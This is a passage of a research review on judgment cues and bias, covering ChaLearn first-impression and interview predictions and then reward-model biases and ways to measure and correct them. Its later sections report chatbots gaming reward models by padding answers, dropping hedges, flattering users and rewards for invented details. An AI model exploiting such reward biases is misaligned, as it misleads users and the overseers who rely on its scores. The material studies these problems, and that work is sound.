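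But the average comes largely from laboratory tasks in which people could practice. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average accuracy of 0.44 and an average G of 0.70 in tasks that offered no chance to learn, compared with 0.60 and 0.85 in tasks that did. The workers who judged ChaLearn's clips never found out what the speakers were really like. Researchers also choose tasks in which the cues carry information, so an average Re of 0.79 is no reason to expect a face to carry as much information about character.

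Across all the tasks, the correlation between how consistent judges were (Rs) and how well their cues predicted the outcome (Re) was only 0.08, so people followed poor cues about as steadily as good ones. A strong and stable weight in an explanation is therefore little evidence that the feature is valid. The 45 field tasks with the necessary data were an exception, with a correlation of 0.52, so outside the laboratory a stable policy may be a weak sign that the cues are valid.

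A rater's choices can carry more accurate information about an item than an explanation based on listed features would suggest. C averaged 0.17 for expert judges and 0.03 for novices. Some of the experts were probably using valid information that the researchers had not recorded. In the example of the organized speakers, a C of 0.2 would raise accuracy from 0.14 to 0.26.

### Explaining who gets an interview

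ChaLearn's 2017 contest shows how easily people can read an explanation of a judgment as a fact about the person judged. In the first stage, entrants predicted each clip's interview score. In the second, they had to explain in words why their system would or would not invite the speaker. Escalante and colleagues imagine the user as a recruiter who needs reasons for a machine's recommendations about candidates who have already passed a technical screening. The speakers in the clips were actually YouTube speakers, so there was no job performance to compare with the scores.

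Seventy-two participants registered, and two teams finished both stages. A jury of specialists in psychology, recruitment and computing scored their explanations from 0 to 5 on several criteria. One was soundness, which meant that the reasons seemed rational and resembled cues that psychologists commonly use. The criteria did not require evidence that the reasons were true of the speaker, so a plausible stereotype could have scored well.

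The BU-NKU team, which also had the most accurate predictions, divided its predicted trait scores into high and low and fitted a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision. The tree matched 94.2% of the invitation labels. One of its explanations attributed a woman's invitation to her "high apparent agreeableness and non-neuroticism impression", which explains one impression, that she should be invited, by two others. Other explanations of this kind are possible. The tree put agreeableness first, whereas the organizers' regression on the workers' own trait scores had given conscientiousness the largest weight.

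The other team, TUD, used features that a person could check, such as facial movements, the number of words spoken and how difficult the language was. It included language because vocabulary might reflect mental ability, and tests of mental ability predict job performance well. One of its reports said that a speaker had used 47 words, which put the clip at the 62nd percentile, and that a higher count usually raised the assessment. The team chose some of its cues with validity in mind, but it fitted the weights to the workers' choices, so the weights measured cue use. Escalante and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown the features to be valid predictors. The jury gave the two teams nearly equal marks for soundness, 3.40 and 3.43.

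The organizers also labeled the speakers' apparent gender, ethnicity and age. If an above-average interview score counts as an invitation, workers invited 56.0% of women and 49.5% of men. They invited 56.2% of Asian speakers, 53.9% of white speakers and 44.4% of African-American speakers. Among women, the youngest adults, aged 19 to 24, had the best chance of an invitation, while men's chances rose with age. The winning system's predictions also rose with age for men. For women, they followed a pattern similar to the workers' judgments but peaked at a slightly older age.

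Interpreting the ethnic gap as information about the speakers would require evidence that the African-American speakers would have done worse in the job, and the dataset contains none. The correlation behind the gap is also small, at −0.068, and it doesn't adjust for other differences between the clips, such as topic or recording quality. The gap describes the workers' choices, whether they responded to ethnicity itself or to something that went with it.

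Some of the variation in the scores can't come from a lasting quality of the speaker. The organizers had cut most of the videos into several clips, and the interview scores of clips from one video had an average standard deviation of 0.064, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who guessed the overall average for every clip would miss by about 0.12. A person's fitness for a job doesn't change between two parts of the same video, so the difference must come from what each clip happens to show, from the workers, or from the small number of comparisons behind each score.

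Escalante and colleagues write that such systems should "explain why the biased human assessor denied the job interview". That is a sensible use, but it treats the explanation as a description of the assessor. A recruiter who reads that a candidate scored low on agreeableness will probably take it as information about the candidate.

### Faces and backgrounds

Researchers have also asked which part of the picture a first-impression predictor uses. Early studies of the ChaLearn data suggested that the background mattered. In *Background Hardly Matters*, Ras, Dotsch and colleagues (2019) noticed that 83% of the test clips in those studies came from videos that had also supplied training clips. A network could have matched the room in a test clip to the score for the same room in training. The background would then have helped to predict the score without being a cue to anything.

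Ras and colleagues divided the data again so that no video appeared in more than one part. They trained three networks separately on the face alone, the background with the face blanked out, both together, and the whole frame. The face predicted the trait scores much better than the background did. Adding the background to the face lowered the correlation for all three networks, significantly for two of them. The background alone still predicted the scores to some extent, but it often included the speaker's body and clothes.

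The result concerns what these networks can extract from single frames. Ras and colleagues leave open how much the workers used the background. The experiment also doesn't test whether the workers' impressions were accurate, because the networks were trained only to predict those impressions. A tidy bedroom might be a better sign of an organized person than any facial feature, but the experiment would have given the same result either way.

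### Whether first impressions are accurate

When researchers average ratings of faces from enough viewers, the averages from different groups agree closely. McCurrie, Beletti and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting First Impressions with Deep Learning*, collected ratings from visitors to a website where people test their mental abilities. They compared the average ratings from two separate groups of 943 people. One group's averages accounted for 93% of the variance in the other's for trustworthiness and 88% for dominance.

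Agreement on this scale describes only the judgment side of the lens, so it can exist even when Re is zero. McCurrie and colleagues were clear about this. They chose to study what people perceived, even for age and IQ, where they could in principle have checked the guesses.

One of their illustrations shows the difficulty. Their networks gave similar scores to photographs of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, and Benedict Cumberbatch, who played him in a film, and also to photographs of Edward Snowden and the actor who played him. Two pairs of photographs prove little, and an actor may happen to be as trustworthy as the person he plays. But the casting and makeup departments only had to match Assange's appearance, and that was apparently enough to create a similar impression.

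Impressions also have consequences whether or not they are accurate. Ras and colleagues cite a review by the psychologist Alexander Todorov and others for "both correlational and causal evidence" linking facial appearance to social outcomes. This makes it harder to test an impression's accuracy by the person's success in life. If employers prefer people who look competent, those people will have better careers, and a competent-looking face will predict success even if it is unrelated to competence.

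A cleaner test needs a measure of the person that doesn't depend on viewers. *What your Facebook Profile Picture Reveals about your Personality* (2017) tried to predict people's own assessments of their personality from their profile pictures. This target differs from ChaLearn's, so the model's weights estimate how a feature relates to what people report about themselves, which is the validity side of the lens. According to *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019), a review, one system for Facebook pictures classified people correctly about 60% of the time on each trait. If the categories were two equal halves, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 2017 paper nevertheless suggests job screening and credit scoring as possible uses.

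The same review describes a study of more than 66,000 Twitter users, in which predictions from profile pictures correlated with conscientiousness at 0.189, accounting for less than 4% of the variance. The personality scores used as the standard were also weak, because the researchers had estimated them from users' tweets with another model.

The features behind these results give little support to the idea that character shows in the face. Conscientious Twitter users were more likely to post a picture with a face in it, while neurotic users tended to avoid showing one. On Facebook, agreeable and extraverted people favored warm colors. These are choices about which picture to post, and such choices can reflect personality even if the shape of a jaw does not. A first-impression predictor trained on standardized portraits would have no information about these choices.

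The two kinds of model are more useful together. An analyst could train one on viewers' ratings and the other on self-reports, using the same pictures and features. The correlation between the two models' predictions would estimate G. If smiling had a large weight in the first model and none in the second, viewers would be relying on a cue that had no validity for self-reported personality. People may describe themselves wrongly, which is partly why ChaLearn did not use personality tests.

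### What a longer answer contains

The view is more plausible for chatbot answers than for faces, because people judge the text of an answer itself, while a face is at most a sign of what the person is like. The most familiar example is the tendency of raters and reward models to favor longer answers. Researchers usually call this a bias, but longer answers also tend to contain more information.

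Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They proposed that an answer's quality, as a judge sees it, is the sum of its information mass and its desirability. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. Desirability covers everything that doesn't depend on length, such as being correct, consistent and inoffensive.

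In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-4 wrote answers to 805 prompts and then judged altered versions against the originals. Some altered versions repeated the same answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information, and these won less than half of their comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost heavily. When the researchers asked for thorough answers that covered all relevant aspects, those usually beat the originals, while the brief answers they asked for usually lost.

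People agreed with the last two results, preferring the detailed version in 61.6% of comparisons and the concise version in only 10.8%. If the judges had preferred length itself, the tripled answers should have won too. GPT-4 was apparently responding to something that usually comes with length, and people may have been doing the same, although the study reports no human judgments of the tripled answers.

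Hu and colleagues then replaced the original answers with others in the same 200-word length band as the version being tested. The human win rate of the detailed answers fell from 61.6% to 56.0%, and that of the concise answers rose from 10.8% to 29.6%. In both cases, matching the length moved the win rate about halfway to 50%. The remaining gap must come from differences between answers of similar length. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 was instructed to write the new answers to a certain length, which may have changed their quality.

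Hu and colleagues measured information with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how varied an answer's content is given the prompt. This measure has its own weakness, because a list of true but useless facts can have high entropy. In their example, a user asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of several hundred words, while people chose the shorter one because the question hardly needed a long answer. Whether length is a valid cue depends on what the user asked, just as mentioning sustainability can improve one answer and spoil another.

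Hu and colleagues also tested ten reward models of the time, and all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. The average scores were 4.09 for detailed answers, 3.23 for the originals and 1.16 for concise ones. Hu and colleagues present this as evidence of length bias in the reward models, but their own decomposition gives reason for caution. The detailed answers contained more information, and people preferred them, so a model that scored answers purely by how informative they were would have produced the same order.

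### When a feature deserves the name "bias"

In terms of the lens model, raters could be called biased toward a feature when they respond to it more strongly than its validity justifies. If 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones solve the user's problem, a rater who can't check the answers, and who scores each by its chance of being useful, will give long answers 0.7 and short ones 0.4. This rater relies on length exactly as much as its validity justifies. A rater who gives them 0.9 and 0.2 is biased toward length, because the scores differ by 0.7 when the real difference is 0.3.

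Both raters' scores would show a positive weight on length, and so would networks trained on them. We can tell that the second rater is biased only from the success rates, which come from outside the ratings, just as Ganzach needed the patients' diagnoses to judge the psychologists. Without such a record, we can't tell whether a reward model's preference for length is a bias.

Even the first rater makes mistakes that some people would call biased. A short answer that solves the problem still gets 0.4, and a long one that fails still gets 0.7. Such mistakes may be acceptable when the goal is to judge chatbot answers quickly. They are much harder to accept when the feature is a job candidate's ethnicity rather than an answer's length. Most people would object to an interviewer who marked candidates down for belonging to a group, even if someone produced a statistic to justify it. In such cases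 people object to using the feature at all, so evidence of its validity doesn't resolve their objection.

The definition doesn't apply to some qualities. If a joke is funny to the extent that people laugh, a feature that makes most people laugh can't bias them about how funny the joke is, though one rater can still differ from the audience.

Validity can also change while the model's weights and the raters stay the same. Suppose a reward model has learned from the first rater to give long answers a lead of 0.3, and a developer uses it to train a chatbot. The chatbot can raise its score by padding its short answers, which doesn't make them more useful. Once half of all the long answers are padded short ones, the success rate of long answers drops from 70% to 55%, and their real advantage over the remaining short ones is 0.15. The reward model still gives long answers a lead of 0.3, so a weight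 that was correct for the original answers is now a bias.

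## Does a feature drive the score or only accompany what does?

Padding a short answer raises its score only if the reward model responds to length itself, rather than to something that usually comes with length, such as thoroughness. Both kinds of model would give longer answers higher scores on average, so a correlation between length and score doesn't distinguish them, and statistical adjustment often doesn't either.

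### A weight that length did not earn

Suppose that raters care only about how thorough an answer is. If every quantity is in standard deviations from its average, a rater's score is simply T, the thoroughness of the answer. Length, L, correlates with thoroughness at 0.6. An analyst who fits a regression to the scores using length alone gets a weight of

Cov(T, L) / Var(L) = 0.6 / 1 = 0.6,

although making an answer longer without making it more thorough would not change its score at all.

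The usual remedy is to control for thoroughness by adding it to the regression. A perfect measure would bring the weight on length down to 0. But the analyst has to estimate thoroughness, perhaps by asking someone to grade it. Suppose the grades have a reliability of 0.5. The measure is then M = T + noise, where the noise varies as much as T does, so M has a variance of 2. The regression looks for a weight a on length and a weight b on M that reproduce the covariances in the data:

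a + 0.6b = 0.6

0.6a + 2b = 1.

The solution is a = 0.37 and b = 0.39. Length keeps about 61% of its false weight because it carries information about the part of thoroughness that the grades don't measure. For a measure with reliability ρ, the leftover weight is 0.6(1 − ρ) / (1 − 0.36ρ), which is 0.09 even when ρ is 0.9. Collecting more answers would make the estimate of 0.37 more precise but would not move it toward 0.

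Controlling for a feature removes only as much of its influence as the measure captures. The regression in *What's In My Human Feedback?* could control for length fully, at least where the effect of length is linear, because words can be counted exactly. There is no equally exact measure of thoroughness, tact or relevance.

### Length in early reward models

In early reward models, longer answers tended to score higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgments of long answers to questions; Stack, with upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, with machine-made preferences between conversations. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of pairs in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Among answers to the same prompt, the models' scores correlated with length at 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD,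 so the correlation was strongest for WebGPT even though its preferences favored longer answers the least.

Chatbots trained with these reward models wrote longer answers. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

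Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the most reward to answers close to a target length. Chatbots trained this way beat their starting versions in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, against 58%, 58% and 63% for chatbots trained with real reward models. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may have favored length themselves. But such a preference can't fully explain the wins, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting chatbot won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the chatbots trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting chatbot ruled out repetitive padding, so the chatbot had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. If so, a reward for length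 can also produce some thoroughness, which makes it even harder to tell which of the two raised the win rate.

Another of their experiments separates the two better. They discarded pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then trained new reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length went from 0.72 to −0.13, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, so the original reward model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and accuracy was still 73.1%. Since length no longer predicted the label in the balanced pairs, the new RLCD model may have been scoring something that long answers tend to contain, though Singhal and colleagues treat the remaining correlation as a bias that is hard to remove.

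### Editing one feature at a time

A more direct test is to change an answer's length and score it again. Reward models suit this kind of experiment because they can score thousands of edited answers in minutes. But it is hard to make an edit that changes only one thing.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) define the effect of a feature as the average difference in score between an answer with the feature and the same answer without it. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write the missing versions, telling it to change only the feature. GPT-4o also made other changes, such as nearly always correcting spelling mistakes.

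To see how much damage this does, they tested a feature that should have no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They scrambled some of the words in reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, fixed the spelling along the way, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite gives

−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0,

as if the reward model disliked opening vowels. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it started with a vowel again. This version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0, because both have correct spelling.

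RATE uses this double rewrite for every answer. As Reber and colleagues scrambled more words, the estimates from a simple comparison of reviews and from single rewrites both fell further below zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero. A second test used a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative, which should hardly respond to length. As they made long reviews in the sample increasingly positive, the estimate from the simple comparison changed with the sample, the estimate from single rewrites changed slightly, and the estimate from double rewrites did not change.

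The correction assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the score independently of the feature under test. Correcting spelling easily meets the first assumption. Changes in length may not, because a language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one, and those changes would not cancel.

It is also unclear what it would mean to change only an answer's length. Lengthening an answer means adding text, and Hu and colleagues' experiments with repeated and detailed answers showed that the result depends on what is added. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction given to the rewriter defines the feature, so an effect of "length" from this method is the effect of whatever GPT-4o does when asked for a longer answer.

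On several leading reward models of the time, double rewrites gave much smaller effect estimates than simple comparisons for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for positive sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of how people had measured it. NCSOFT built one of the models to fix biases in FsfairX, including its bias toward length. The simple comparison suggested a large improvement, but double rewrites showed a smaller one and a possible new penalty on complex answers.

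The average can also hide a difference between the effects of adding a feature and removing it. Shortening long answers might lower their scores a lot while lengthening short ones raises theirs only a little, so Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately before combining them.

### Testing an explanation in both directions

RATE requires an analyst to name the feature first. A language model can instead compare two scored answers and propose an explanation, but plausible explanations are easy to produce, so *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each one with two edits. An editor adds the named behavior to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise that answer's score and the second should lower the other's.

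GPT-4o proposed three explanations for each of 300 pairs of answers for three reward models, and between 35.0% and 38.1% of the explanations passed both tests. If edits were equally likely to raise or lower a score regardless of the explanation, and the two results were independent, 25% would pass. Explanations from an older method, which picks from a fixed list of qualities such as clarity, passed 19% to 23% of the time.

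He and colleagues then used the test results to train smaller language models, which had already learned to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, to prefer explanations that had passed to ones that had failed. The trained models' pass rates were between 38.0% and 48.4%, so even the best one failed the test more than half the time.

Requiring both tests gives some protection against a careless editor, because an editor that also tidies up the rest of the answer makes the first test easier to pass and the second harder. The protection is incomplete because the two edits apply to different answers. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user asks why waves are always on land, and the proposed explanation is that the reward model scores answers higher for asking which type of wave the user means. Adding such a question raised the weaker answer's score by 2.47 points, while removing a similar request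 from the stronger answer lowered its score by only 0.31. The first edit had also deleted a stray question about whether there are water waves on the moon. The explanation passed, but much of the 2.47 may be a reward for that deletion.

Mistakes like this may be uncommon. Two language models graded a sample of the edits on how well they changed the target behavior and preserved everything else, and their average marks were above 9 out of 10. One of the graders had made the edits itself, but the other gave similar marks.

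The explanations also had some practical use. He and colleagues identified six suspicious patterns in 50 pairs scored by one reward model, including higher scores for padding, polished vocabulary and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They added these features to rejected answers and retrained three reward models on the results. On a test of resistance to such tricks, the score of one model, FsfairX, rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Retraining it on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score only to 74.8%, so targeting the patterns accounts for about three of the 7.6 points gained.

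### Searching for biases nobody has named

An automated search can use the same kind of edit. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that led a major ranking at the time. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that might raise the score. Other language models write versions of answers with and without each feature. The search keeps features that raise the reward model's score but that a judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, tends to reject. It then generates variations on those features and repeats the process.

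One line of the search began with a typing error in a sampled answer about politics. The first proposal was that spelling mistakes raised the reward model's scores, but they lowered them by 0.40 on average. Repeated words lowered scores by 0.76, while extra spaces between words raised them by 0.91. The search ended with triple spaces, which raised scores by 0.41 even though the judge preferred the versions containing them only 3% of the time. The effect appeared in many but not all conversational topics. Raters are very unlikely to have wanted triple spaces, so this is a clear case of an explanation that describes the network but not the raters.

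The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates in seven of them. Ten held up on new prompts, with three different language models making the edits. In the search, inventing a quotation from an official raised the score for questions about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested the broader practice of inventing specific details, which raised scores by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the invented details only 16% of the time.

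A feature may also matter only for some prompts, so averaging over all prompts can hide its effect. Lists raised scores when users asked for instructions for everyday tasks, but had no clear advantage across a broad mix of prompts.

To find out what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases by adding a bonus to the scores of answers with a known feature, such as an opening "Sure" or a bulleted list. They added random noise to imitate everything else that affects a score. The first stage of the search could still propose the right feature when the bonus was small compared with the noise. The number of sampled answers with the feature mattered more. Recall was best when there were a fair number of answers both with and without it, and dropped when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. The test also covered only the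 first stage, and later rounds can find features that no sampled answer had, as they did with triple spaces.

The search counts a feature as a bias when a reward model and Claude disagree about it. Wang and colleagues checked by hand that the final candidates looked undesirable. That judgment is reasonable for triple spaces but less convincing for adding brief explanations of technical terms to answers about consciousness, which some readers would welcome.

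### Newer reward models that penalize length

Developers responded to the early findings on length by filtering their training data, and some went too far. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: the three from Skywork with different base models, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on a small network, DeBERTa. They used school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, a language model wrote an incorrect solution and a correct one of similar length, averaging 184 and 171 words, then expanded the correct one to an average of 477 words.

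A reward model that ignored length would score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often in both versions, but none of the five did. DeBERTa performed close to chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct one when it was longer. Several of the newer models were more likely to choose the wrong solution when the right one was long. Expanding the solutions might have introduced mistakes, which would justify some of the lower scores, but DeBERTa's results show that expansion does not lower scores in every model.

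The Skywork model based on Llama shows that a feature's correlation with the score can be very different from its effect on the score. Across a varied set of answers, the model's scores correlated weakly and positively with length (0.267), but it was one of the models that penalized the expanded solutions. The tasks differ, so length may affect the score differently in each. But both results would also occur if the model rewarded content and penalized padding.

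Fein and colleagues also edited features other than length. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a wrong answer, all five models scored it lower than the same answer stated plainly. Hedging a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Every model's accuracy also depended on where the correct option appeared, varying by between 2% and 28%.

The other two models were more sycophantic than the Skywork models. The Allen Institute's model favored a user's wrong answer in 58% of cases and DeBERTa in 63%, compared with at most 43% for Skywork's.

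### Removing a feature from inside the model

Editing the answer changes what goes into the network. Fein and colleagues also changed what happens inside it. For length, they recorded the list of numbers h that the network produces just before the final score, averaged the lists for expanded solutions and for concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that separates long answers from short ones. They then removed each answer's component along it:

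h(new) = h − (p · h) p.

If the last layer is a weighted sum, r = w · h, removing a unit direction p from h changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p). Suppose a network penalizes length, with w · p = −0.2, and p · h is 5 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. Removing p raises the long answer's score by 1.0 and the short one's by 0.2, which cancels the long answer's 0.8-point penalty relative to the short one.

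This brought accuracy for long and short solutions closer together without lowering accuracy for the short ones. It worked for DeBERTa, which had favored length, and for the newer models, which had penalized it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and on those answers DeBERTa's correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The direction was therefore fairly general, even though it was found with school mathematics. Similar interventions reduced the penalty on hedging in all five models and the effect of position in three.

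A direction can contain useful information as well as bias. Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, then measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for the high label and whether it ranked the question correctly. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model. For another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although removing half of each component left it unchanged. The second model's preference for confident answers had partly tracked whether it could identify the correct answer.

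This treatment did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues found no way to make the reward models agree less with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as agreeing less with correct ones. Inside the network, signals of agreement with the user apparently overlap with signals that the answer is right. They also argue that removing one direction can't correct the reward models' tendency to favor the style of particular language models, because style is entangled with content and its effect varies with the prompt.

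Other ways to correct a score rely more heavily on correlation. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, shows their effects. It includes each correct and incorrect answer in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the incorrect answer in Normal ones, and the plainer style in Hard ones. A reward model that judged only content would do equally well on all three.

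| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, unchanged | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, trend with length subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, selected neurons held constant | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, unchanged | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, training pairs reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

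The FsfairX results come from Shinoda and colleagues. To subtract the trend, an analyst fits a curve to scores by length and removes everything the curve accounts for. Afterward, FsfairX was better at identifying the correct answer when the incorrect one was longer, so it had begun to penalize length. The opening example shows why. If the score is really T and the analyst subtracts the 0.6L that length appears to contribute, the corrected score is T − 0.6L, which is lower for the longer of two equally thorough answers.

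Shinoda and colleagues' method finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or overlap with the prompt. It then holds those neurons at their typical values, so they can't respond to differences between answers. This avoids the loss on Easy comparisons. It hardly changes FsfairX, but it raises Hard accuracy by two points on a smaller reward model. Choosing neurons by correlation also repeats the original problem, because a neuron that tracks thoroughness would correlate with length too.

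In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) changed the training data instead. They estimated how each preference pair affected performance on RM-Bench, gave more weight to pairs that helped on Hard comparisons, and retrained. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard comparisons, fell by 14.0 on Easy ones, and barely changed on Normal ones, so the reward model had become less reliant on style without getting better at judging content. The same weighting of pairs also reduced reliance on style in smaller and larger Gemma models, and partly in a Llama model. This suggests that much of the reliance comes from the preference data rather than the particular network.

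### What happens when one bias is gone

Removing a feature from the score doesn't stop a chatbot from exploiting the others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes.

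Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedges take up words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so dropping the hedges pays twice. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen even if the reward model treats confidence exactly as before. Suppose length and confidence each have a variance of 1 among the starting chatbot's answers, with a covariance of −0.5 because hedged answers are longer. The reward is a × length + b × confidence. If both features are normally distributed and the drift penalty β is 1, the formula for the best-scoring chatbot shifts their averages by

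length: a − 0.5b

confidence: b − 0.5a.

With a = b = 1, length and confidence both rise by 0.5. If a developer removes the reward for length (a = 0), length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1, twice as much as before, even though its weight, b, is unchanged.

The experiment doesn't fully establish why accuracy fell. Shorter answers also give a chatbot less room to work through a question, which could lower accuracy even without any pressure toward confidence. The loss was fairly specific, since accuracy on multiple-choice questions and resistance to sycophancy did not fall.

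Sycophancy might still be a risk elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the chatbot and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favor responses that take the person's side.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the chatbot tends to write, and the test set doesn't include that information. Confirming success would require measuring several features in the trained chatbot's own answers. None of the 30 published works on reducing biases that they reviewed reported enough to do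 this.

They also rechecked the method of subtracting the trend with length from the scores. Across answers to many prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, it left all four newer reward models scoring longer answers lower. Preference pairs don't determine how scores on different prompts compare, so the correlation across prompts partly measures differences between prompts. Developers care about the correlation within a prompt, because training compares a chatbot's answer with other answers to the same prompt.

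### Giving raters the same edits

A careful edit can show that a feature drives a reward model's score, for the kind of edit and the prompts tested. It doesn't show whether raters also rely on that feature, because the model would give the edited answers the same scores either way.

Showing people the original answers alongside the padded copies would settle whether they share the model's preference for padding. If padding raises a reward model's score by 0.3 points, raters who respond to padding as the model does should choose the padded copy about 57% of the time. If they choose it half the time or less, the model learned a preference that the raters don't share. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 57% from 50% fairly reliably.

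The raters should compare two rewritten versions, as in RATE, because they would also notice if only one version had its spelling corrected. They should resemble the people who supplied the training labels, and a language model can replace them only if there is evidence that it responds to the same edits in the same way. The result is easy to guess for triple spaces but not for hedging, because crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment also marked cautious answers down, so the reward models may have learned their penalty from people.

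## Do reward models and people favor the same features?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that chatbots tend to overuse by giving reward models and people the same edited answers.

### One set of edits for models and people

The features were length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (touching on many points without explaining any). Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from real chatbot users. Testing for sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so the researchers generated questions such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Most of the questions for vagueness were about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

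GPT-4o answered each question and then used RATE's double rewrite to make two versions, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. For four of the features, the judges were American and British workers recruited through the website Prolific. Judging vagueness required expertise, so three of the researchers did it themselves. Excluding ties and three-way splits left 85 to 98 pairs per feature.

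Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data scored the same pairs. Three chatbots (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also picked the better answer in each pair, since developers often use chatbots in place of human judges.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which a model's choice conflicts with the majority of the three raters.

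The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, and the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They also chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

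These conflict rates are easier to interpret next to what chance would produce. If a model chooses the edited version at rate s and people choose it at rate h, and the two sets of choices are otherwise unrelated, they will conflict in

s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)

of the pairs. For structure, with both rates at about 0.895, that is 19%. The observed figure was about 15%, so most of the agreement on structure exists because models and people both nearly always chose the structured version. It says little about whether the models can tell when a list is out of place. For jargon, chance would produce 49% conflict, slightly less than the reward models actually had.

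Some of the conflict between reward models and people comes from raters disagreeing with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing at random between two answers are unanimous a quarter of the time, so chance agreement is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%, or a little less if some call a tie. The rates were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so raters' agreement about particular pairs was close to chance. Agreement was higher for jargon (77.3%), structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

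Such noise can account for a lot of conflict. If the wider population splits 60–40 on every pair, the majority of three raters will match the population's majority only 65% of the time, and a model that always predicts the population's majority correctly will still show 35% miscalibration. Individual raters aren't very consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use stored information about users, ten raters repeated their comparisons three days later and chose the same side 68% of the time.

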